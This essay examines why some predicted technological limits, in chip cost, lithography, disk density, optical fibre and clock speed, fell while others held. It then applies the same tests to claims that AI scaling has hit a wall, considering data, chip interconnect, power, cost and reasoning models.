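For most of the chip industry's history, transistors got cheaper even as factories got more expensive. Moore reported in 1995 that a memory chip with more than four million transistors sold for less than a single transistor had in 1960. He estimated that the cost per transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold, or 37 percent a year. Doering projected, based largely on the roadmap, that from 1999 to 2014 the cost of a square centimetre of silicon would rise slowly and the cost per transistor would fall by about 18 percent a year.

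The decline in cost per transistor seems to have ended at the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC began mass-producing around 2012. According to Tom's Hardware, Milind Shah of Google found that the cost had stayed flat or risen since then. Zvi Or-Bach, head of a company that develops three-dimensional chips, reached a similar conclusion in 2014, though his business stood to gain from an end to conventional shrinking.

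Several recent articles say that the cost per transistor is now rising. Design & Reuse and Simon-Kucher both base this on a 50 percent jump in the price of a finished wafer, from about $20,000 at 3 nanometres to $30,000 at 2 nanometres. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives the same 2-nanometre price but cites supply-chain sources who put the 3-nanometre price at $25,000 to $27,000.

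Density matters as much as price. Live in the Future puts the density improvement from 3 to 2 nanometres at 15 to 23 percent. The next table shows how the price per transistor changes under each assumption, if the same share of chips works.

| Rise in wafer price | Density up 15% | Density up 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4% | −11% |
| 20% | +4% | −2% |
| 50% | +30% | +22% |

If the supply-chain figures are right, the price per transistor has barely changed. At the old rate of 18 percent a year, it would have fallen by about 45 percent over three years. There is therefore good evidence that the decline has stalled, but the claim that it has reversed depends on a disputed price. The 1.6-nanometre process may settle the question, because TSMC is reportedly considering charging $45,000 per wafer, according to HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*.

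These figures are also prices rather than production costs. According to TrendForce, TSMC's most advanced factories were running at full capacity in 2025, so part of any increase may be profit.

Customers keep buying the new chips because, besides being denser, they use less power or run faster. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre process cuts power use by 30 percent or raises performance by 15 percent compared with its 3-nanometre process. A data centre that runs its processors around the clock can save more money from lower electricity use than it would from cheaper transistors.

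Designers also use less of the expensive silicon by splitting a processor into several small chips, called chiplets, and using the newest process only for the parts that benefit. AMD and Intel both do this. Joining the chiplets costs money and tends to increase power use, so the method suits desktop computers and servers better than phones.

### How growth paid the bill

Moore attributed the industry's progress partly to a "fantastically elastic market". Demand is elastic when a fall in price raises the quantity sold enough to increase total spending. If the cost per transistor falls by 18 percent a year and revenue grows by 15 percent, the number of transistors sold has to grow by about 40 percent. Chipmakers found enough new uses for transistors to sell them all, and the revenue paid for the next, more expensive factory.

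Moore also saw that this could not continue forever. Chips made up about 0.1 percent of the world's economic output in 1986. On the trend of the time, they would reach 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025 and all of it by mid-century. Moore did not expect the share to go much above 1 percent. Because costs were growing exponentially and revenue could not keep up for long, he expected money to determine the speed of progress. He thought this was at least as big a problem as printing features of a tenth of a micrometre.

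Moore was right that money would become a constraint, but the industry kept going for decades by slowing the growth in plant costs and concentrating production in fewer companies. It can't concentrate production much further, because only three manufacturers are left.

Cost may already have stopped chipmakers from using larger wafers. They tried and failed to move from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre wafers in the early 2010s, though no law of nature rules out a larger wafer. Hyper-NA, a planned EUV machine with an even larger aperture, could be the next advance limited by cost. Simon-Kucher expects it in the early 2030s at a price that could exceed $700 million.

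Whether chipmakers pay for the next way around a limit will depend largely on demand. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that rising costs might once have forced a pause in developing the most advanced chips, and that AI is the first market large enough to cover them. If so, a fall in AI spending could stop chips from shrinking even though engineers already know how to make them smaller.

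## What separated the limits that fell from those that held

Demand explains why companies keep paying to get around limits, but not why some limits fell and others held. The table compares the main cases. In each, a limit on a particular design held at least roughly, while a broader measure of the technology kept improving.

| Case | Law | Assumed fixed | What changed | Narrow limit that held | Wider measure that kept improving |
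|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical lithography, 1977 | Diffraction, R = k1λ/NA | Mirror optics, k1 of 1, depth of focus three times the line width | Lenses, resists, control of focus | An aperture of about 0.167 for scanning mirror machines | Finest line printed with light |
| 193 nm lithography | Diffraction, with k1 at least 0.25 | One exposure per layer | Multiple patterning, then EUV | Half-pitch of 36 nm in one exposure | Half-pitch on the finished chip |
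| Magnetic disks, 1997 | Heat reverses small grains, exp(KuV/kT) | Grains in the plane of the disk, many grains per bit | Perpendicular grains, fewer grains per bit, HAMR | Roughly 100–200 Gb/in² for in-plane recording | Density of disks on sale |
| Optical fibre, 2009–2015 | Shannon's formula with Kerr distortion | One light path, about 5 THz of bandwidth | More fibres, more cores, more bandwidth | Spectral efficiency of one path at a given distance | Capacity of a cable |
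| Gate oxide, 1999–2001 | Tunnelling, exp(−2κt) | Silicon dioxide as the insulator | Hafnium-based insulator, metal gate | About 1.2 nm of silicon dioxide | Transistors per chip |
| Clock speed, 2001–2007 | Thermal spread of electron energies | Falling supply voltage | Several cores per chip | Roughly 5–6 GHz in desktop processors | Total work done per chip |

Clock speed is the odd one out, because there the roadmap's contributors forecast an improvement that never came.

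### The verdict depends on the wording

In a single exposure, 193-nanometre light cannot print a half-pitch below 36 nanometres. Factories got below that by exposing each layer more than once, so the prediction that chips made with this light would stop at 36 nanometres was wrong.

The fibre forecasts divide the same way. Winzer was right about spectral efficiency and wrong about the total, because researchers later used more bandwidth.

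Hard disk limits are harder to classify. Charap and colleagues forecast a limit of 36 gigabits per square inch for in-plane recording, and in-plane drives passed that figure before the first perpendicular drive shipped, so the forecast was wrong even for the method it specified. Thompson and Best's later estimate of 100 to 200 gigabits held up much better, but manufacturers abandoned in-plane recording at about that density, so nobody found out how much further it could have gone.

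Even a specialist in limits can misjudge what a limit applies to. With 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.4, diffraction limits the distance from one line to the next to λ/2.8, or 69 nanometres. The lines themselves can be half as wide, about 34 nanometres, so diffraction never ruled out a 45-nanometre half-pitch. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a review published in Nature, treats 69 nanometres as the limit on feature size. Factories used the same light for chip generations called 45 to 22 nanometres, and Markov comments that "some limits are formulated to be broken". Half-pitches below about 34 nanometres required multiple exposures, each of which stayed within the diffraction limit.

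Which reading of a limit matters depends on who is using the prediction. A company that made heads for in-plane recording needed to know when that method would end, but a company that stored data on disks did not. The limit on clock speed still constrains anyone running a program that can't be divided among several cores, however much total work the chip can do.

### Quantities that engineers can still change

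In 1977 lithographers treated the aperture, k1 and the ratio of depth of focus to line width as constants, but all three turned out to be adjustable. This suggests testing a predicted limit by checking whether anyone could still change a quantity in its formula. Markov similarly advises that understanding a limit's assumptions is a key to getting around it.

Nearly every formula for a limit, including the limits that held, contains a quantity that engineers can change. For example, the minimum voltage swing needed to switch a transistor off is proportional to temperature, and engineers know how to cool a chip. Similarly, manufacturers of optical fibre can vary how strongly the glass responds to light.

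A better test is how far the limit moves when the quantity changes by a realistic amount. Tripling the aperture of a lithography lens makes the lines three times finer. Doubling the anisotropy of a magnetic grain lets a manufacturer halve its area without making it less stable. But making fibre a thousand times less nonlinear would only double the spectral efficiency of a link that starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. The Kerr effect is adjustable in principle, but in Shannon's formula spectral efficiency grows only logarithmically with the signal-to-noise ratio.

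Companies also have to be willing to make the change. Meindl, in *Ultra Large Scale Integration and Beyond*, separates fundamental limits, which he calls immutable laws of nature, from material limits, which are specific to a substance but "do not change frequently in practice". He correctly predicted that silicon would probably keep its central place for the next two decades. Chipmakers replaced the insulator on top of the silicon because they could keep almost everything else.

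This test is also easier to apply in hindsight. The experts of 1977 had k1 in their formula but didn't know how far it would fall.

### Techniques already in the laboratory

Most of the successful ways around a limit were old ideas, including immersion and coherent detection. The most striking example is perpendicular recording, which the industry knew about for decades and had good reasons to dismiss. Manufacturers had nothing to gain by switching until in-plane recording ran into problems.

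Some limits fell despite a long list of obstacles. Thompson and Best calculated that a disk storing a terabit per square inch would need a head about thirty times as sensitive, tracks about a hundred times as dense, and a gap between head and disk of about 2 nanometres, the size of a lubricant molecule. They admitted that this sounded like science fiction, but said the densities of 2000 would have sounded the same in 1980. Disks now store more than two terabits per square inch.

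Many techniques that worked in the laboratory, such as X-ray lithography, never became established in factories. Markov recalls a demonstration around 2004 in which live viruses arranged materials into tiny patterns. The viruses were more than 20 nanometres across, and ordinary lithography soon overtook this method.

In 2014, Markov described tunnel transistors as one step beyond the fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers were then adopting. They still haven't replaced the standard transistor because they usually carry too little current.

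Perpendicular recording roughly matched the existing method on the measures that mattered, and its advantage grew as bits shrank. A tunnel transistor is better on one measure but much worse on another that is essential for a fast processor. The comparison suggests that a working device is weak evidence that a limit will fall, unless the device also meets the product's other requirements or is getting close.

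Markov gives a more extreme example. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. A circuit that never erases information escapes this limit. Researchers have built such circuits from superconductors, and at 4 kelvin they use less energy than Landauer's threshold. But engineers apparently can't scale them up to a useful size, so the workaround hasn't affected the computers people buy.

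A new technique also depends on other companies' products. Lithography with 248-nanometre lasers, for example, had to wait for new lens materials and resists. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* describes research by Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner into why some new technologies replace old ones quickly and others take decades. They examined the ecosystem around each technology as well as the competing technologies.

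### Exponential laws

A limit seems likely to hold when it follows an exponential law, because going even slightly past it does enormous damage. The leakage that kept chipmakers from lowering the threshold voltage rises exponentially as that voltage falls.

Thermal leakage and tunnelling through the gate oxide are both exponential effects, and in 2002 Taur named both among the fundamental factors that limit transistors. By 2007 Intel was selling chips that got around the tunnelling problem, but the thermal limit still holds in commercial processors.

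Designers got around the limit on oxide thickness because they wanted a thin oxide only to give the gate more control over the channel, and a thicker layer of a different material gave them the same control. The limit on voltage held because they wanted a low voltage to save energy, and no other material could provide the same saving at a high voltage.

Disks also got far past a limit based on an exponential law. The exponent contains the grain's anisotropy, so small changes in anisotropy greatly lengthen or shorten the time a grain keeps its data. If a grain keeps its data for ten years, raising its anisotropy by 10 percent extends that to more than 500 years. Designers used this gain to make the grains smaller.

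An exponential law mainly rules out compromises, such as disks that keep their data for less time. It is much weaker evidence of whether engineers can substitute a different material or design.

### Customers who will pay

No expensive way around a limit has reached mass production without strong demand from customers. Chipmakers paid hundreds of millions of dollars for individual machines because denser chips sold. The proposed move to 450-millimetre wafers lacked that demand and did not reach mass production. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014), 80 percent of the cost of a processed wafer came from tools that work through it area by area. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, so those tools take 2.25 times as long to process it. Even if the other costs per wafer stayed the same, the cost per unit of area would fall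 by only 11 percent, before counting the cost of new equipment.

Money doesn't guarantee success, as IBM found with X-rays. Customers also don't always accept the drawbacks of getting past a limit. Buyers were ready to pay for faster processors, but most would not accept the heat and the cooling equipment that came with them. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz project in 2004 because, Markov writes, the chip's high power density called for awkward cooling.

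How much room is left before a limit can depend on how much performance engineers are willing to give up. Markov puts the lowest workable supply voltage at about 0.2 volts, a fifth of the usual level in 2014. Circuits that run near or below their threshold voltage may use a hundred times less energy, but they are slow. There is a lot of room left to lower the voltage if only energy per operation matters, but a company that sells desktop processors can't use most of it.

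Getting around most of the later limits therefore seems to have required a willingness to accept tradeoffs, but that willingness doesn't distinguish these cases well from the failures. It is also hard to observe in advance. In 1977, no one asked chipmakers how shallow a depth of focus they would accept to keep making smaller chips.

### Another route to the same goal

In almost every case in the table, someone reached the goal by a different route. Factories split a pattern between two masks, network operators lit a second fibre, and processor designers added cores. Whether another route existed is the criterion that fits the record best, partly because it is so easy to meet. If the goal is broad enough, such as "more computing", some measure of it will nearly always keep rising.

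The other route usually delivers less than the original one would have. A second fibre, for example, doesn't make each bit cheaper.

There is also a physical limit on what dividing the work can achieve. It comes from a 1988 paper by David Fisher, and Markov considers it one of the few limits on computing that are reasonably tight. Signals travel at a finite speed. In t steps, a processor can therefore receive results only from units within a distance proportional to t. On a flat chip there are about t² such units, and each can perform t steps, so together they can perform about t³. In a three-dimensional block the total is about t⁴. A calculation that needs T steps on one processor therefore takes at least about

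t = T^(1/3) on a flat chip, or t = T^(1/4) in a block

Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a trillion steps takes at least 10,000 time steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a three-dimensional block. Adding more processors can't shorten those times, because the extra processors would be too far away to contribute in time. Stacking chips in layers allows a greater speedup, but a stack of two or three layers is still nearly flat.

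In the theory of algorithms, accepting an approximate answer gets around some limits but not others. Finding the shortest route through a large set of points is very hard in general, but fast methods can find one close to the shortest, which is good enough for a delivery company. Markov contrasts this with the maximum clique problem, which asks for the largest group in a network whose members are all directly linked to one another. For that problem, even a good approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer.

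A combination of these tests fits the cases better than any single one. A limit was likely to fall when engineers could move it a long way without spoiling another property the product needed. Better lenses, perpendicular grains and hafnium insulators met this condition, but tunnel transistors and refrigerated processors did not. However, this rule comes from half a dozen cases whose outcomes are known, and anyone choosing among five criteria with that knowledge will find a combination that fits.

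### Research on limits in general

A few researchers have looked beyond single cases. Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of the disk drive industry, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, compared manufacturers using the same kinds of component and found that they ran into the supposed limit at different densities. If physics alone had set the limit, they should all have reached it at about the same density. Henderson reports his view that the technology was "too complex" to forecast accurately.

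Christensen's result shows that a company's own experience is a poor guide to where a physical limit lies, because its engineers may be less skilled than a rival's or may have stopped trying sooner. There may still have been a physical limit further on. The study covers only one industry, in which components improved unusually fast.

*The S-Curve of Technological Evolution: Strategic Law or Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?* (Sood and Tellis, 2004) used a wider sample, with performance data for 23 technologies. In a 2005 article based on 14 technologies in four markets, Sood and Tellis found that the data contradicted a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, then stayed flat again. Competing technologies could overtake each other more than once, or never.

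If that pattern is common, a plateau is poor evidence that a technology has reached its limit. Seagate's heat-assisted drives arrived in 2024, but in 2020, after years of slow growth in density, an observer could easily have concluded that hard disks were finished. A plateau can also be permanent, as it has been so far for clock speeds, and while it is happening, an observer can't tell from the shape of the curve whether it will end.

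Markov asks how tight each limit is, meaning how close engineers can get to it. He sorts limits on computing by level, from fundamental laws through materials and devices to circuits and whole systems. Limits that follow from first principles tend to be too loose to matter. At room temperature, Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. A 100-watt chip with a billion logic gates running at 3 gigahertz uses about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per gate in each cycle, more than ten thousand times as much. Other calculations from basic physics put the end of Moore's law 150 or 600 years away, while the industry's own roadmap put it 10 to 20 years away.

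Most of the limits that stop engineers in practice depend on a material or a design, and Markov concludes that engineers can often circumvent them. Limits derived only from natural law are safe to rely on, but they are usually too far beyond current technology to help a forecaster, and nearer limits normally include assumptions that may fail.

He also warns that people who promote a new technology often make the opposite mistake, assuming solutions that nobody has developed yet and overlooking important limits. A 2004 roadmap for quantum computing forecast 50 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by 2012. He thinks persistent trouble with a new technology may even be a sign of a limit that nobody has identified. His paper reviews limits that he selected and doesn't measure how often limits of each kind fall.

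### Why these cases give no base rate

The cases above can't show what share of predicted limits turn out to be wrong, because most of those predictions are famous for having failed. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS*, a chapter from the French research institute CEA-LETI, lists barriers that technical papers had announced for silicon chips at 1 micrometre, 100 nanometres and 10 nanometres, and reports that all had proved wrong so far. Such a list is persuasive, but few people compile similar lists of forecasts that came true.

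Selective retelling can make failed predictions seem much more common than they are. Suppose that 20 out of 100 predicted limits were wrong, and that people are ten times as likely to retell a failure as a success. Failures would then make up about 71 percent of the stories. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, an online discussion of old predictions, makes the same point about forecasts in general, saying that researchers who don't choose forecasts systematically end up with those from people who were right or spectacularly wrong.

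Repeated forecasts also inflate the count of failed limits. The predicted end of optical lithography moved from 1.44 micrometres to about 0.2 in four steps. It may be fairer to count these as one repeated mistake rather than four separate ones, because the forecasters worked in the same industry, read the same journals and kept underestimating lenses and focus control.

Some correct warnings are still remembered, though people tend to remember them for reasons other than their accuracy. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart of the heat that processors give off per unit of area, with a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun marked for comparison. Three years later Pat Gelsinger, the company's chief technology officer, forecast that processors would run at 30 gigahertz by 2010. Semiconductor Engineering says the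 forecast failed because of power. Anyone at Intel who had learned from lithography to distrust predicted limits would have sided with Gelsinger.

Researchers have systematically checked other kinds of forecast. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead. They cover technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources. Mullins and her colleagues could establish the outcome of 435. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years off.

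Mullins found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and that forecasters were as likely to put an event too early as too late. These findings don't necessarily favour people who extrapolate progress over experts who predict an end to it, because Mullins counted forecast events and their dates, not technical limits. Gelsinger's figure of 30 gigahertz followed a trend too. The researchers also couldn't verify more than 40 percent of the usable forecasts, and those may have differed from the rest.

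In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they called very likely. According to Open Philanthropy, judges considered about 45 percent of these forecasts accurate. The result is hard to interpret because many of the descriptions were vague and nobody had asked other experts at the time how likely each innovation was. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) broke the list down by field and found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct.

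This supports modest optimism about the technologies in the table, since people who expected new things from computers and communication in 1967 were usually right. It can't be used to estimate how often predicted limits fail, because Kahn and Wiener listed things they thought somebody would achieve by some means, while a predicted limit is a claim that one method will stop at a certain number.

The chip industry's roadmaps would make a better sample, because their contributors marked the red cells before anyone knew how the problems would turn out. A researcher could take every red cell in the 2001 edition and check whether manufacturers met the requirement on time, met it late or no longer needed to meet it. The cells are not independent, however, and Kyu's check covered only one row.

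## Judging claims that AI scaling has hit a wall

AI developers have improved language models, the programs behind chatbots, largely by scaling them, which means giving them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more text to learn from and more computation. Critics have said since 2022 that scaling was reaching its limits, and news reports said the same in November 2024. The best models have improved faster since then than in the years before.

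### A curve fitted to experiments

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 14 percent, and a loss of 1 to 37 percent.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper from OpenAI, described how the loss L falls as the training computing C grows:

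L = (C₀ / C)^α

C₀ is a constant, and the exponent α is about 0.05. Using ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing. The formula has included these steeply diminishing returns from the start, so observing them is not evidence of a wall.

The exponent is uncertain. Text is never completely predictable, so many researchers add a floor below which the loss cannot fall. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted its own training runs with and without a floor, and also found that large runs improve more slowly than small ones.

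| Fit | Exponent | Computing needed to halve the loss above any floor |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted in the 2020 paper, no floor | 0.054 | × 380,000 |
| 2026, no floor | 0.044 | × 7 million |
| 2026, with a floor | 0.065 | × 43,000 |
| 2026, large runs only | 0.032 | × 2.6 billion |

Leaving the loss floor out of a scaling-law fit can make the exponent look less than half its true size, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). If the true exponent were 0.1, halving the loss above the floor would take about a thousand times the computing, instead of the million times implied by an exponent of 0.05.

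The 2020 paper also predicted that its own scaling laws would break down. Its equations for computing and data contradict each other far beyond the model sizes the researchers had tested, and they expected their predictions to fail before that point. They estimated that the contradiction occurs at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, but this could be wrong by a factor of ten either way because it depends heavily on the exact exponents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls the scaling law a local empirical model and not a universal theorem. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same point in 2024 when he said that "these are not physical laws" and compared them to Moore's law (quoted in Gary Marcus, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, 2025).

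*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the scaling curve's exponent for models that are short of data from two properties of text: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions matched experiments on two collections of text. If the theory also holds for the largest models, that exponent is a property of human language, and developers could change it only by training on something else.

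### Four predicted walls

People who predict an end to scaling usually expect one of four shortages. For each, the table lists what the forecaster assumes will stay fixed, what could change and who would have to pay for it.

| Predicted wall | Held fixed | What could change | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text runs out | Models learn mainly from new human writing | Repeated text, video, problems with checkable answers | Developers, in computing and data |
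| Chips can't exchange data fast enough | Length of a run, size of a batch, shape of the model | Longer runs, larger batches, models with fewer layers | Developers and chipmakers |
| Power plants and buildings take too long | Investors wait for results before each expansion | Building in advance, quicker permits | Investors and power companies |
| Money runs out | Revenue grows more slowly than training costs | Revenue, chip prices, better algorithms | Customers and investors |

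### Text

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If developers use r tokens per parameter, a run of C operations therefore needs

D = √(r × C / 6)

tokens. The need for text grows with the square root of the computing, but r depends on the design. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, collected values for different kinds of model. An influential 2022 result put r at 20, and Meta later measured 40 for a large model of its own. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computing but needs more text. Nesov suggests an r of about 120 for a model that uses one parameter in eight and 240 for one that uses one in 32. The next table applies the formula to a run that he thought possible in 2026 and to one for 2028.

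| Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (2026) | Text for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (2028) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 115 trillion tokens | 410 trillion |
| 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

When Nesov wrote, the largest disclosed training sets held 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion before filtering. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the public stock of human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

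Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times. Nesov cites experiments in which repeating text about five times worked almost as well as having five times as much, and up to 15 repetitions were still somewhat useful. Forty trillion tokens repeated five times would nearly be enough for the 2026 run at an r of about 80, but far from enough for the 2028 run at 240. A reader objected that the experiments used much smaller collections, and that repetition might help less with very large ones because they may already contain the same facts in many wordings. Nesov replied that repeating good text can still be better than adding bad text. In one test, training twice on the half of a collection that most resembled Wikipedia gave better results than training once on the whole collection.

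The amount of human writing is finite, but when running out of it stops progress depends on how models learn, so that date is a limit of the models' design.

### Moving data between chips

A large training run splits the work among many thousands of chips. After each batch of text, the chips have to combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. If a run needs ten million updates in three months, each update has to take less than 0.8 seconds, and adding chips doesn't help once most of that time is spent sending data. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but beyond a certain size, making the batches larger adds little to what the model learns from each update.

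Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), calculated that for a three-month run these delays start to waste a lot of the chips' capacity at about 10²⁸ FLOP and make runs above about 10³¹ FLOP infeasible. Nesov's 2028 run is five times the first figure, so this wall is close if nothing changes. But both figures also depend on how far developers can enlarge the batch and how many layers the model has. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers might allow much larger runs. The finite speed of signals is a physical limit, as in Fisher's argument about parallel computing, but the 10³¹ figure could change with the design of the model and its training.

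### Power and construction time

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, argued in 2025 that computing would grow more slowly because each larger step takes longer to build. It estimated how long a company waits between deciding to invest and using the result.

| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
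| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, a tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

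The argument assumes that investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. They might not wait, and builders can also work faster than usual, as when Elon Musk's xAI finished the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. In a separate report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the possible bottlenecks up to 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome.

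By late 2026 the slowdown had not reached the leading companies. Epoch AI found in November that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Each quarter's addition to the world's AI computing capacity, by contrast, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A company that grows faster than the world total has to take a larger share of it each year, which can't continue for long.

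Local opposition to data centres is a newer obstacle. Thirteen American states together have 70 percent of the data centre capacity planned for 2028. Ten of them were electing governors in November 2026, and nine candidates wanted to pause new construction (Linford, 2026, *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races*).

### Money

Nesov forecast a slowdown mainly because of cost. He calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Chips provide about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. A system on this trend would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considered implausible unless AI had become far more profitable by then.

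Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. If spending then stopped growing, further growth would come only from better chips, at 1.4-fold a year, and the next factor of 2,000 would take 22 years. Nesov therefore expected much slower growth after some point between 2027 and 2029.

Nesov's readers mostly disputed the size of the slowdown. One pointed out that chip companies could cut their profit margins, but Nesov put the avoidable margin at no more than 60 percent of a system's cost, which shortens the 22 years by less than three. Another estimated long-run growth at 1.56-fold a year, based on how many chips factories can make, which shortens the 22 years to about 17. A third expected progress not to slow until 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn how to use the computing they already have.

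This is a limit of cost, so where it falls depends on how much customers spend. The chip industry paid to get past earlier limits with sales that grew about 15 percent a year, whereas the cost of the largest AI training systems was more than doubling every year. AI revenue has so far grown even faster than that cost. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

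### Two arguments from December 2025

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run AI models on cheaper hardware, made a broader prediction based on the physics of chips. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Dettmers argued that moving data has become the main bottleneck in computing, and that chips have kept improving mainly through tricks that work only once, such as storing numbers less precisely. He concluded that steady progress would need exponentially more resources, and he thought scaling had perhaps a year or two left.

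Dettmers is right that some of these tricks will run out. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts memory use fourfold, and only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit. Dan Fu replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* that developers use only a small part of what their chips can do, and that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware. Much of AI's progress also doesn't come from chips, which is a larger problem for Dettmers's argument. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years, six times faster than the price of computing (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

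Sara Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) uses this kind of progress to support a different conclusion. She argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing, since small models now often beat much larger ones from a few years earlier. That is a reason not to rely only on making models larger, but it doesn't mean AI will stop improving.

### After the reports of November 2024

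The reports were about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to them, companies were getting less from larger pretraining runs than they had hoped. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing.

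GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That was about 8 points more than OpenAI's GPT-4o from the previous November. Models of GPT-4.5's type had been gaining about 6 points a year, and it was 2 points above that trend, so pretraining was still working about as well as before. GPT-4.5 looked bad because OpenAI had already released o1, which scored 142.7, in December 2024.

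o1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This also eases the shortage of text, because the model produces its own attempts. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year (Epoch AI). An analysis of four measures of AI ability, also by Epoch AI, found that three had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models.

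Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026. The trend since 2024 gives 168 for that date, with a 90 percent range of about 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the range. The older trend, extended to the same date, gives about 146. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the new score is only one data point.

### Which input carried the gains

More pretraining cannot explain the improvement in 2025. According to the AI news site Transformer, each earlier version of GPT was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher.

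Part of the reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. A run of that size would have occupied around half of them for three months, and the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Reinforcement learning gave similar gains for a tiny fraction of the cost, at least at first. By late 2025 it was beginning to cost about as much as pretraining, and Epoch's researchers thought spending on it could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than another year. The quick gain from starting with low spending was therefore temporary.

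*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, notes that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 although computing costs rose no faster than before. Its author took this as a sign that AI depends less on computing than people had believed, but still expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to data and the computing used in training. This split can only be rough, because researchers also need computing for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

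So better methods probably contributed most, as in optical lithography, where engineers moved the limit by lowering k1 and raising the aperture rather than by shortening the wavelength. The comparison also suggests a weakness in the 2024 forecast, which may have been reasonable about the returns to larger pretraining runs, but which many people understood as a forecast about AI as a whole.

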